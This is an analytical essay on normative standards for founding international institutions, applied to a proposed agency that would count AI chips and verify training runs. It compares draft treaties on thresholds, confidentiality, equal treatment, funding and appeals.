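Jacob Barrett examines this kind of uncertainty in *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2020). He points out that to judge an institutional arrangement, we have to predict its outcome and then judge how just that outcome is. Philosophers mostly discuss the second step, but the first can go wrong because institutions interact. Barrett suggests that generous welfare programmes and open borders might each make a country more just, but together might overstretch the programmes. The order of reforms can also matter, since voters may no longer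 support generous welfare if a country opens its borders first.

An anti-poverty body could run into the same trouble. Free grain helps hungry families, and loans help local farmers grow more. If the body offers both, the free grain may push down prices until the farmers cannot repay. If the standard is to make the worst-off as well off as possible, the founders still don't know whether to offer grain, loans or both. By contrast, they need no economic forecast to understand a rule that officials must give reasons for refusing an application. Uncertainty about effects is therefore a greater problem for standards about outcomes than for standards about procedure. It still affects procedural standards, since a right of appeal may delay food that people need this week.

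### Starting from a failure

Founders could avoid some of this uncertainty by starting with something that has gone wrong. Barrett describes this problem-solving approach, drawing mainly on Wiens's *Prescribing Institutions without Ideal Theory*. Reformers identify a particular injustice, look for its causes, and propose changes that would remove or reduce it. Like Sen's opponents of slavery, they do not need a picture of a perfectly just world.

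This approach would help the five governments that could not choose between a grain reserve and a cash fund. If the harvest has failed and the markets are empty, cash will mostly raise prices. If the shops have food but families have lost their wages, cash may help them faster than imported grain. The diagnosis can also give a design standard. If district officials hid an earlier famine because they feared dismissal, a new body needs its own surveys and should not rely on their reports. The atomic agency's inspectors gained wider powers in a similar way, after the discovery of what they had missed in Iraq.

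One drawback is that somebody has to suffer the failure first, although founders can often study failures elsewhere. Barrett objects that a narrow solution can prevent a better one later. People who benefit from a reform may defend it after it has stopped being useful. For example, farmers who sell to a grain reserve could campaign against replacing it with cash. Some philosophers conclude that reformers need a long-term ideal to guide them. Barrett replies that the complexity that makes narrow reforms risky also prevents anyone from identifying that ideal with much confidence.

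He recommends institutions that are "better at getting better". They should be able to try many promising solutions, keep those that succeed, drop those that fail, and learn from both. An anti-poverty body might send grain to one district and cash to another, have independent researchers compare the results, and let each programme expire unless the members renew it. Founders can write these procedures into a charter without knowing which programme will work.

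The researchers still need to agree on what counts as success. If grain saves more lives but cash leaves families with fewer debts, they cannot say which is better without a view about which outcome matters more. The experiment also disadvantages the district that receives the worse programme, so people there should have some say in whether it goes ahead.

### Legitimacy as a lower standard

Founders are unlikely to agree on what full justice requires, so they may do better to start with legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. People subject to those rules have a reason to follow them, or at least not to interfere, even if they dislike a particular rule.

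Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for setting a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice. First, people disagree so much about justice that if they supported only fully just institutions, they could not coordinate their support for any. Second, even if they agreed, progress towards justice would still need effective institutions, so withholding support from every imperfect one would be self-defeating. Calling an institution legitimate but flawed means that people should reform it rather than reject it.

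Buchanan and Keohane propose three criteria for what an institution does. One of these, minimal moral acceptability, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence. It does not require the institution to protect everyone's rights. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution must do something merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. For example, an anti-poverty body would not become illegitimate by failing to run hospitals.

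Comparative benefit means that the institution provides benefits people could not otherwise obtain. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better and changing over would not be too burdensome. Institutional integrity means that the institution's conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example of a failure of integrity is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which allowed Iraq to sell oil and buy food while under sanctions in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The most serious charge was that the UN's oversight bodies had not followed the UN's own procedures.

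The more of these criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. They are not strict conditions, so people may have reason to accept a body that lacks integrity if it protects basic rights and every alternative is worse. But a trade body that violates human rights cannot make up for this by increasing trade.

Consent is another standard. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that any institution is legitimate if states have agreed to it, because many governments abuse their own citizens and cannot confer legitimacy they lack. If every state had to agree, tyrannies could veto any institution. They give more weight to democracies that respect rights, and presume that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of these democracies. Even this consent is not sufficient, because a weak democracy has little choice but to join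 the World Trade Organization, and democratic governments tend to neglect people who cannot vote for them.

An institution therefore also has to be accountable in other ways. Accountability requires standards, information about whether officials meet them, and people able to impose a penalty if they don't. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. They want outsiders to be able to challenge who holds officials to account, and by what standards. This requires officials to publish usable information and give public reasons for their more important policies. It also requires journalists, campaigners and researchers independent enough to check what officials tell them.

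### What founders can write into a charter

Some of these standards apply to a draft charter, while others apply only to what officials and members do later.

| Standard | What a draft charter can settle | What only conduct can show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | No rule orders or permits serious violations of human rights | Officials do not persist in such violations |
| Comparative benefit | The body's powers and budget suit its task | It achieves more than feasible alternatives would |
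| Institutional integrity | Its procedures do not predictably defeat its goals | Officials follow the procedures and pursue the goals |
| Consent | Which states must join, and when they must renew their consent | Democracies that respect rights continue to consent |
| Accountability | Who may judge officials, by what standards and with what penalties | Those people use their powers, and outsiders can get the terms changed |
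| Transparency | What officials must publish and explain | They publish it in a usable form, and outsiders check it |

Before an institution opens, its draft charter can fail any of these tests but cannot fully pass them. If a charter let every member veto every delivery of food, critics could object before a famine occurred. Buchanan and Keohane raise a similar doubt about the Security Council, whose way of making decisions may prevent it from stopping large-scale abuses of human rights. However, a charter's wording cannot show in advance that officials will be honest, and Rawls's test for rules on paper has the same limit.

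Chong Un Choe, writing in Public Reason (2012), objects that Buchanan's accounts of legitimacy provide no means of putting them into effect. When a bank in the United States lends to a poor customer, state and federal laws protect her from unfair terms. Choe finds no comparable protection for a poor country that borrows from the World Bank. Choe proposes requiring due process and formal equality, including rules on impartiality, review and fair dealing.

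These are good things to put in a charter, partly because drafters can specify them in detail before the body opens. But the Oil-for-Food case suggests that they are not enough, since the complaint there was that United Nations bodies ignored the organization's own procedures. A charter also needs provisions that expose such neglect early. Buchanan and Keohane point out that outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution is breaking its own rules, but can tell whether it refuses to release the information they would need to find out. They compare the outsiders to a used-car buyer, who has reason to suspect the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. If the charter of an anti-poverty body requires it to publish every delivery within a month, outsiders can start checking its conduct a month after the first delivery.

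### Accepting a flawed first version

Nagel expects effective global institutions to come before fair ones, because powerful states will accept only institutions that suit their interests. But once global institutions hold real power, people will be able to make demands of them and may gradually force them to become fairer. He is thinking of the history of the state, in which rulers first concentrated power and their subjects later won a share in it.

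Nagel's claim predicts how justice might come about, but it does not excuse anyone for designing an unjust institution. Many rulers have concentrated power and kept it, so the history is also less encouraging than it may seem. Yet if Nagel is even partly right, a government that refuses to join any unfair institution may end up with no institution to improve.

An invented comparison shows what refusal can cost. Powerful donors offer to found a body at once that would feed 6 million people a year, but they insist on controlling its board. A fairer body would feed 9 million, but it could not open for five years and might never open at all. Over twenty years, the flawed body provides

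6 million × 20 = 120 million

years of food for one person. If p is the probability that the fairer body opens, its expected total is

9 million × 15 × p = 135 million × p.

Even if accepting the flawed body meant giving up the fairer one for good, waiting would feed more people only if p were above about 0.89.

The calculation leaves out what the donors might do with their control. If they would withhold food from their enemies' citizens, the body could fail the test of minimal moral acceptability even if it fed many people elsewhere. If they would only give contracts to their own companies, then by Buchanan and Keohane's standards it would probably be better to accept the body and try to reform it.

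It also matters whether anyone will be able to remove the flaw. The atomic agency began with weak powers that later grew, but since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has let five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to its other members, and any amendment needs the approval of all five. Founders can therefore be fairly relaxed about a small budget or a narrow task, which members can expand once they trust the body. They should be much more reluctant to give a permanent privilege to states that could later veto its removal. If the donors will not join without control of the board, the founders could offer it for ten years, after which it would lapse unless the other members voted to renew it.

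## Standards for an international agency that monitors AI compute

An international agency that monitored compute would have to locate the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and find out what their owners do with them. Developers train a leading model by running thousands of these chips together, so inspectors who had located the large groups of chips would know where someone could train one. They would then have to check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

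Chips are easier to count than software because they are physical objects that a few companies make and sell. Once a developer has put a model online for anyone to download, nobody can say how many copies exist or recall them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning roughly that outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it and anyone can measure it.

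Researchers measure the amount of training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are the individual calculations that chips perform. Models trained with more FLOP have tended to be more capable, so a FLOP threshold can pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Exceeding the threshold doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and an agency that relied on it would be measuring computation instead of danger, which is harder to measure.

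### Who can inspect anything now

No international body has the power to count chips or inspect data centres. Krawec (2026) noted in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that no international regulator for AI existed, and that was still true in early December 2026.

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeal asks UN members to consider founding a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States and China did not sign it.

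That same week the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

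China has meanwhile sponsored its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which 29 countries signed a treaty to establish in July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance, and mentions no right of inspection.

The European Commission has more power than any of these bodies, but its power is over AI models rather than chips. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models...*. The EU's AI Act treats a model as posing a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's powers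 give it leverage over companies that want European customers, but do not let it inspect data centres in places such as Texas or Guizhou.

National governments could do more at home by ordering the owners of large groups of chips to register them and checking the registrations against sales records. But a later government can cancel such orders. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

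Some of the companies concerned also want an inspector. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three favoured independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the US government's role. A body led by one of the two main rival countries would be unlikely to reassure the other.

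### What the proposals settle in advance

The most detailed proposal is an annotated draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and fear it would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, perhaps for decades.

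The draft measures groups of chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip made by Nvidia. Its main limits are:

| Limit | Figure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |
| Monitored training | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval before starting |
| Further training of older models | 10²³ FLOP | Governments must prohibit anything above this |
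| New training | 10²⁴ FLOP | Governments must prohibit anything above this |

These figures fit together. At the low numerical precision that developers often use, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them work at half their full speed, they perform

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶

operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists and small laboratories could therefore keep their chips at home without coming close to the prohibited scale. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected.

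Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters in their territory, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register, which they would then update every 90 days. The chips could remain privately owned. A large data centre could stay where it is, with monitors inside. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

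Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so they propose reaching the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. This is a sensible response, provided that the early stages would be useful even without the later ones. A register of large data centres probably would be, since governments could use it for several kinds of agreement.

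The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the draft, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same limits on training, but the institution is very different.

| | *An International Agreement* | *A Tentative Draft* |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | The United States and China at first | 15 states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected ones |
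| Decisions | By consensus, with a veto for each member over the technical staff | Mostly by majority, with one vote each |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All members pay, on a scale derived from the United Nations' |
| Approval of monitored training | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time |
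| Information about declared training | Staff share it with the United States and China | Staff keep it confidential unless they find a violation |

People who agree completely about what an agency should monitor can still disagree about who should run it, because facts about chips don't determine whether its council should have two members or fifteen.

Other proposals address how inspectors would check what data centres are doing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system for rival states that do not trust each other's equipment. A data centre's operator declares what its chips have been doing. Devices on the data centre's network supply a record to compare with the declaration, and other computers repeat some of the work to see whether the results match. Each side supplies computers it trusts for this purpose, and the two sides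 cross-check their answers. Engineers could add the system to existing data centres instead of waiting for a new generation of chips with built-in safeguards, which could take years.

In a June 2026 proposal from Uppsala University, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Under treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. Institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as much as states did when inspecting each other.

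Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new organisation that would monitor compute remotely and continuously, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They note that governments tend not to request inspections of suspicious sites, known as challenge inspections, when the suspected state has a powerful ally. Under their proposal, an unusual pattern in the data would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

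Krawec looked at 24 of the methods that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors use and asked whether each could have a counterpart for AI. She rates a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She gives voluntary reports from developers a middle rating. She gives a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low rating, because no body exists that could demand the inventory.

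### The missing agent

With that last rating, Krawec is judging what people could put into practice soon. The rating sounds like the agency objection, but Krawec does not suggest that the standard is empty until the body exists.

The objection is weaker here than it is against global equality. De Bres thought that separate governments could act on a principle that covers one kind of activity, even if only a world state could manage the whole global order. Monitoring large groups of chips is one kind of activity, and it involves a small number of governments and companies, all of which can make decisions and carry them out.

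The weak version is easily satisfied here, since it requires only that someone can do something towards the principle. A government can require registration, a chip maker can keep records of its buyers, and researchers can build Krawec's database. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of leading models in ways that others can verify and audit. If they are right, governments can do more than take token steps.

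The strong version requires an agent that can fulfil the principle now, so the answer depends on the principle. If the principle is that every government should know who owns the large clusters in its territory, the American and Chinese governments could probably fulfil it for most of their chips within months. If it is that the two countries should each be able to check the other's training, they could do that too without founding a new institution. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missile production this way after 1987. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

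A worldwide principle would instead require that every country have reliable assurance about all the others. Nobody can fulfil it today, so the strong version, read literally, implies that it does not yet apply. But the principle requires a result, and governments that can found a body to produce that result have no better excuse than the father who could telephone a doctor. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would leave less to create, because it would give the work to a network of national AI safety institutes, several of which already exist, with authority to pause training if the risks were unacceptable.

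Rules about the agency's own behaviour, such as the rule that inspectors must not reveal trade secrets, are design standards. Until the agency exists, they can guide only the people who write its charter.

Some capable agents may be unable to sign an agreement. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. *An International Agreement* suggests in its notes following the nuclear example. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taiwan, the agent that matters most to a scheme for monitoring AI compute, could similarly take part without joining the scheme.

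Governments mostly lack the will to build such an agency. Kratsios said that the United States would oppose one, not that it was unable to help build one. His government's refusal does affect what others can achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither the US nor the Chinese government gains much by halting first, but either could still make a conditional pledge, for example to admit inspectors to its largest data centres once the other does. Smaller countries could make the same pledge at little risk.

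Whether anyone has a duty to create such an agency depends on the danger. If very large training runs put people everywhere at serious risk, the countries that host them resemble the three with factories on the river, and need a common monitor to avoid harming others. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will reject the comparison, and philosophical argument cannot settle how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues rely on surveys and public statements in which many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. Still, a risk well below 10 per cent might justify a register of chips, even if it did not justify a halt lasting decades.

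### Five standards: the author's analysis

Many of the provisions below appear in the proposals, but this report's author drew the distinction between what people must do now, what a charter can settle and what only experience can show. This distinction applies to any agency that counts chips and checks training, whether or not its founders want to stop superintelligence.

#### Confidentiality of inspected data

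Inspectors might see trade secrets, medical records or military work. An operator who expects leaks will resist inspection, and a government will back the operator.

Engineers and operators have to act first. They need to test a system such as Cankaya's in a working data centre, with each side trying to learn more than it should, before any government can rely on it. Governments also need laws that let inspectors in and punish any who disclose what they find. They can pass these laws before the agency exists, as part of their own regulation of data centres.

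A charter can specify what information may leave an inspected facility. Under *An International Agreement*, inspectors read training data and code under supervision, the facility logs their access, and they may not take away storage devices. But the agency's staff share information about declared training with the American and Chinese governments, which both have AI companies of their own, so the rule protects a French or Indian developer poorly. The rule in *A Tentative Draft* is better because staff would disclose details only if they found a violation, and would then disclose them to every member so that each could judge for itself.

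Too much secrecy would make the agency impossible to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish totals, such as how many sites inspectors visited in each country and how many reports they disputed, while keeping the contents of particular sites private. Founders can write this rule before the agency exists, but they can't yet know how often inspectors will leak information or whether the monitoring will need more data than planned.

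#### Equal treatment of states

Equal treatment plausibly means that the agency applies the same scrutiny to a given cluster of chips whichever country it is in. Visiting every country equally often would make little sense, because most have few large data centres.

Even a rule that looks equal can fail this test. *A Tentative Draft* would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any member's territory. Suppose one country has 1,000 large data centres and another has 10. Twenty inspections could cover only 2 per cent of the first country's centres, but would be enough to visit each of the second country's twice. A limit that rose with the number of chips would be fairer.

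The two-member council is a clearer departure. A developer in Kenya would need the consent of an American and a Chinese inspector before starting a monitored training run, while no Kenyan would have a say over training in California or Beijing. The council also approves challenge inspections and decides by consensus, which seems to let either member block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power lies and that an agreement with few decision-makers can respond faster. They expect the council to grow, but if it chooses its own new members, either of the first two can block additions.

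*A Tentative Draft* would let eight of fifteen members approve an inspection, so the ten elected members could send inspectors to a permanent member even if all five permanent members objected. That is much fairer, but it may be why the United States and China would refuse to join. If founders have to concede more power to these two states, they should at least set an end date for that privilege. States with few chips have the most reason to act now, and they can agree on a common position before the United States and China have written the text.

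Automatic triggers would help too, since a computer applies the same test to an ally and an enemy. But where to set them is a matter for trial and error. Suppose that the agency watches 5,000 sites, of which 10 are breaking the rules. Each month its system flags 90 per cent of the violators and 1 per cent of the others:

10 × 0.9 = 9 and 4,990 × 0.01 ≈ 50.

Only about 15 per cent of the flagged sites are then in violation. Inspectors would spend most of their time at compliant data centres, and if some countries' computing patterns looked unusual, those countries would receive more than their share of visits. Nobody can measure this effect until the system has run for some time.

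#### Limits on the mandate

An agency that starts by counting chips can end up supervising much more. Both drafts also restrict research that would make AI more capable. *A Tentative Draft* suggests that staff might monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do such research. As a last resort, it would authorise member states to sabotage AI projects or destroy hardware by military force, in both member and non-member countries.

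A charter can separate the power to monitor compute from the power to punish violations. It might allow the agency to count chips, verify declarations and report violations, and leave any penalty to governments acting under other law. It might also give staff no authority over computers below a certain size. Such rules are easy to write, and outsiders can tell fairly quickly when someone breaks them.

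The hard part is deciding how the thresholds can change. In both drafts, the director-general can change them immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. This is a good rule because it allows quick action and sets a deadline for approval. It would be safer with a limit on the size of these changes. For example, the director-general could lower the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, but would need an amendment to go below that.

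Legislators should work out now which powers they would never hand over to the agency, since a serious accident would put them under pressure to decide quickly. How far the agency will need to expand depends on how AI develops. If developers find ways to train capable models with far fewer chips, the original mandate may become useless, and members will have to choose between a wider mandate and none.

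#### Independence from the largest funders

Under the two-member plan, the states that run the agency also pay for all of it. Either could threaten to withhold funding, and both have companies with an interest in what the inspectors conclude.

The division of costs affects how long the agency can operate after losing a contributor. Suppose it spends 100 million dollars a year and has 40 million in reserve. If two states each pay half and one stops, the reserve covers the gap for less than ten months. If no state pays more than 20 million, the reserve can cover the loss of the largest contributor for at least two years, which gives the others time to make up the difference. A charter can set both the contribution ceiling and the reserve. *A Tentative Draft* already provides for contributions from all members, with a floor and a ceiling, although the council would choose the figures.

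It would also let members give extra money for safety research and training. Founders should keep this money in a separate account, so that nobody can reward the inspectors for a favourable report by paying for their laboratory.

Governments other than the two largest can act on this standard now by offering regular contributions. Their money would give the agency's founders an alternative when a large donor demands control of the board. Independence from companies may be harder to secure. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it. The charter can require a waiting period before inspectors join such companies, but a long one might deter the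 people the agency most needs.

No budget rule protects an agency completely. The United States, for example, imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court without being a member. It will not be clear whether the inspectors can report against a powerful state until they have had to do so.

#### A right of appeal

A mistaken order to stop training could delay a developer by months, cost it a great deal of money, and hold up useful work, such as work on a medical model. The developer needs to be able to complain to someone who did not make the decision.

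Neither draft quite provides this. Under *An International Agreement*, either the American or the Chinese inspector may withhold approval, and the article granting this power includes no appeal. *A Tentative Draft* lets a government appeal to the director or the executive council about excessive delay. In disputes between members, the accused government must also acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the council can intervene. But the council appoints the director and oversees the staff, so it would be judging its own agency. A company or a researcher would have to persuade a government to bring the case.

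Founders can design an appeals process without knowing anything about future technology. They can set up a review panel whose members the council cannot dismiss, require written reasons for every refusal, and let affected developers appeal to the panel directly. They also have to decide whether an order stays in force during an appeal. Suspending it could let a developer finish a dangerous training run before the panel rules, while keeping it in force could let the agency win by delaying. The best rule is probably to keep the order in force but have it lapse if the panel doesn't rule within, say, 21 days.

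Governments that already regulate AI can start by giving developers such a right at home. The panel could also learn from the European Commission's first decisions against model providers, which will show what kinds of evidence the two sides dispute. Only experience would show whether 21 days is long enough to understand a technical dispute, and whether the panel ever rules against the agency. If it never did, the reason might be careful inspectors or a timid panel.

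### Weak analogies, ageing thresholds and concentrated power

Much of the case for a monitoring agency rests on comparisons with nuclear and chemical weapons, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why these comparisons are weaker than they look. First, sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge what a model can do as well as check what is present. Second, AI inspectors' skills are worth far more to industry than chemical inspectors' skills. Third, the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

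Scher and colleagues say that earlier treaties show that governments can put such measures in place, but do not show that the measures would work for AI. That seems right, and it matters more for some of the five standards than for others. Only tests on chips can support the claim that inspectors will detect a prohibited training run, whereas the case for an appeal panel or a ceiling on contributions does not depend on whether chips resemble uranium.

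Thresholds are a more serious problem, because they go out of date even if everyone obeys them. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000, which suggests how little anyone knows about where danger begins. Critics add that the link between computation and capability is only an observed pattern. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that the amount needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would in three years take

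10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²².

After slightly more than four years, training the model would take fewer than 10²² operations, and developers could do it without telling anyone. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, falling from 16 chips to about one over two and a half years. The estimated rate is an average of past progress, and a single invention can bring two years' worth of progress at once.

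Revising the threshold regularly helps for a while. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal in which governments meet every year to reset the limit, and they cite another paper that recommends revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. But an agency that keeps lowering its threshold will eventually be monitoring ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues agree would be wrong. They therefore propose restricting research as well, which they call "normally a bad idea" but think necessary here.

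The limit on the agency's mandate conflicts with the purpose of the halt. Founders who refuse to let the agency police research should expect its chip count to become less informative each year. They might still want the count for the several years of warning it could give about the largest projects, but they could not honestly promise that it would prevent superintelligence.

The remaining objection is that the agency would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues concede that central data centres, monitored training and lists of researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the most powerful technology in history.

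The reply may be correct, but it compares the agreement only with having no agreement. It gives no reason to prefer a council of two governments to a council of fifteen, or to let the same body keep the register, approve the training and hear the complaints. Someone could accept everything Scher and colleagues say about the danger and still ask for a less concentrated version. The best argument against a less concentrated version is that the United States and China would reject it, but so far neither has agreed to any version.
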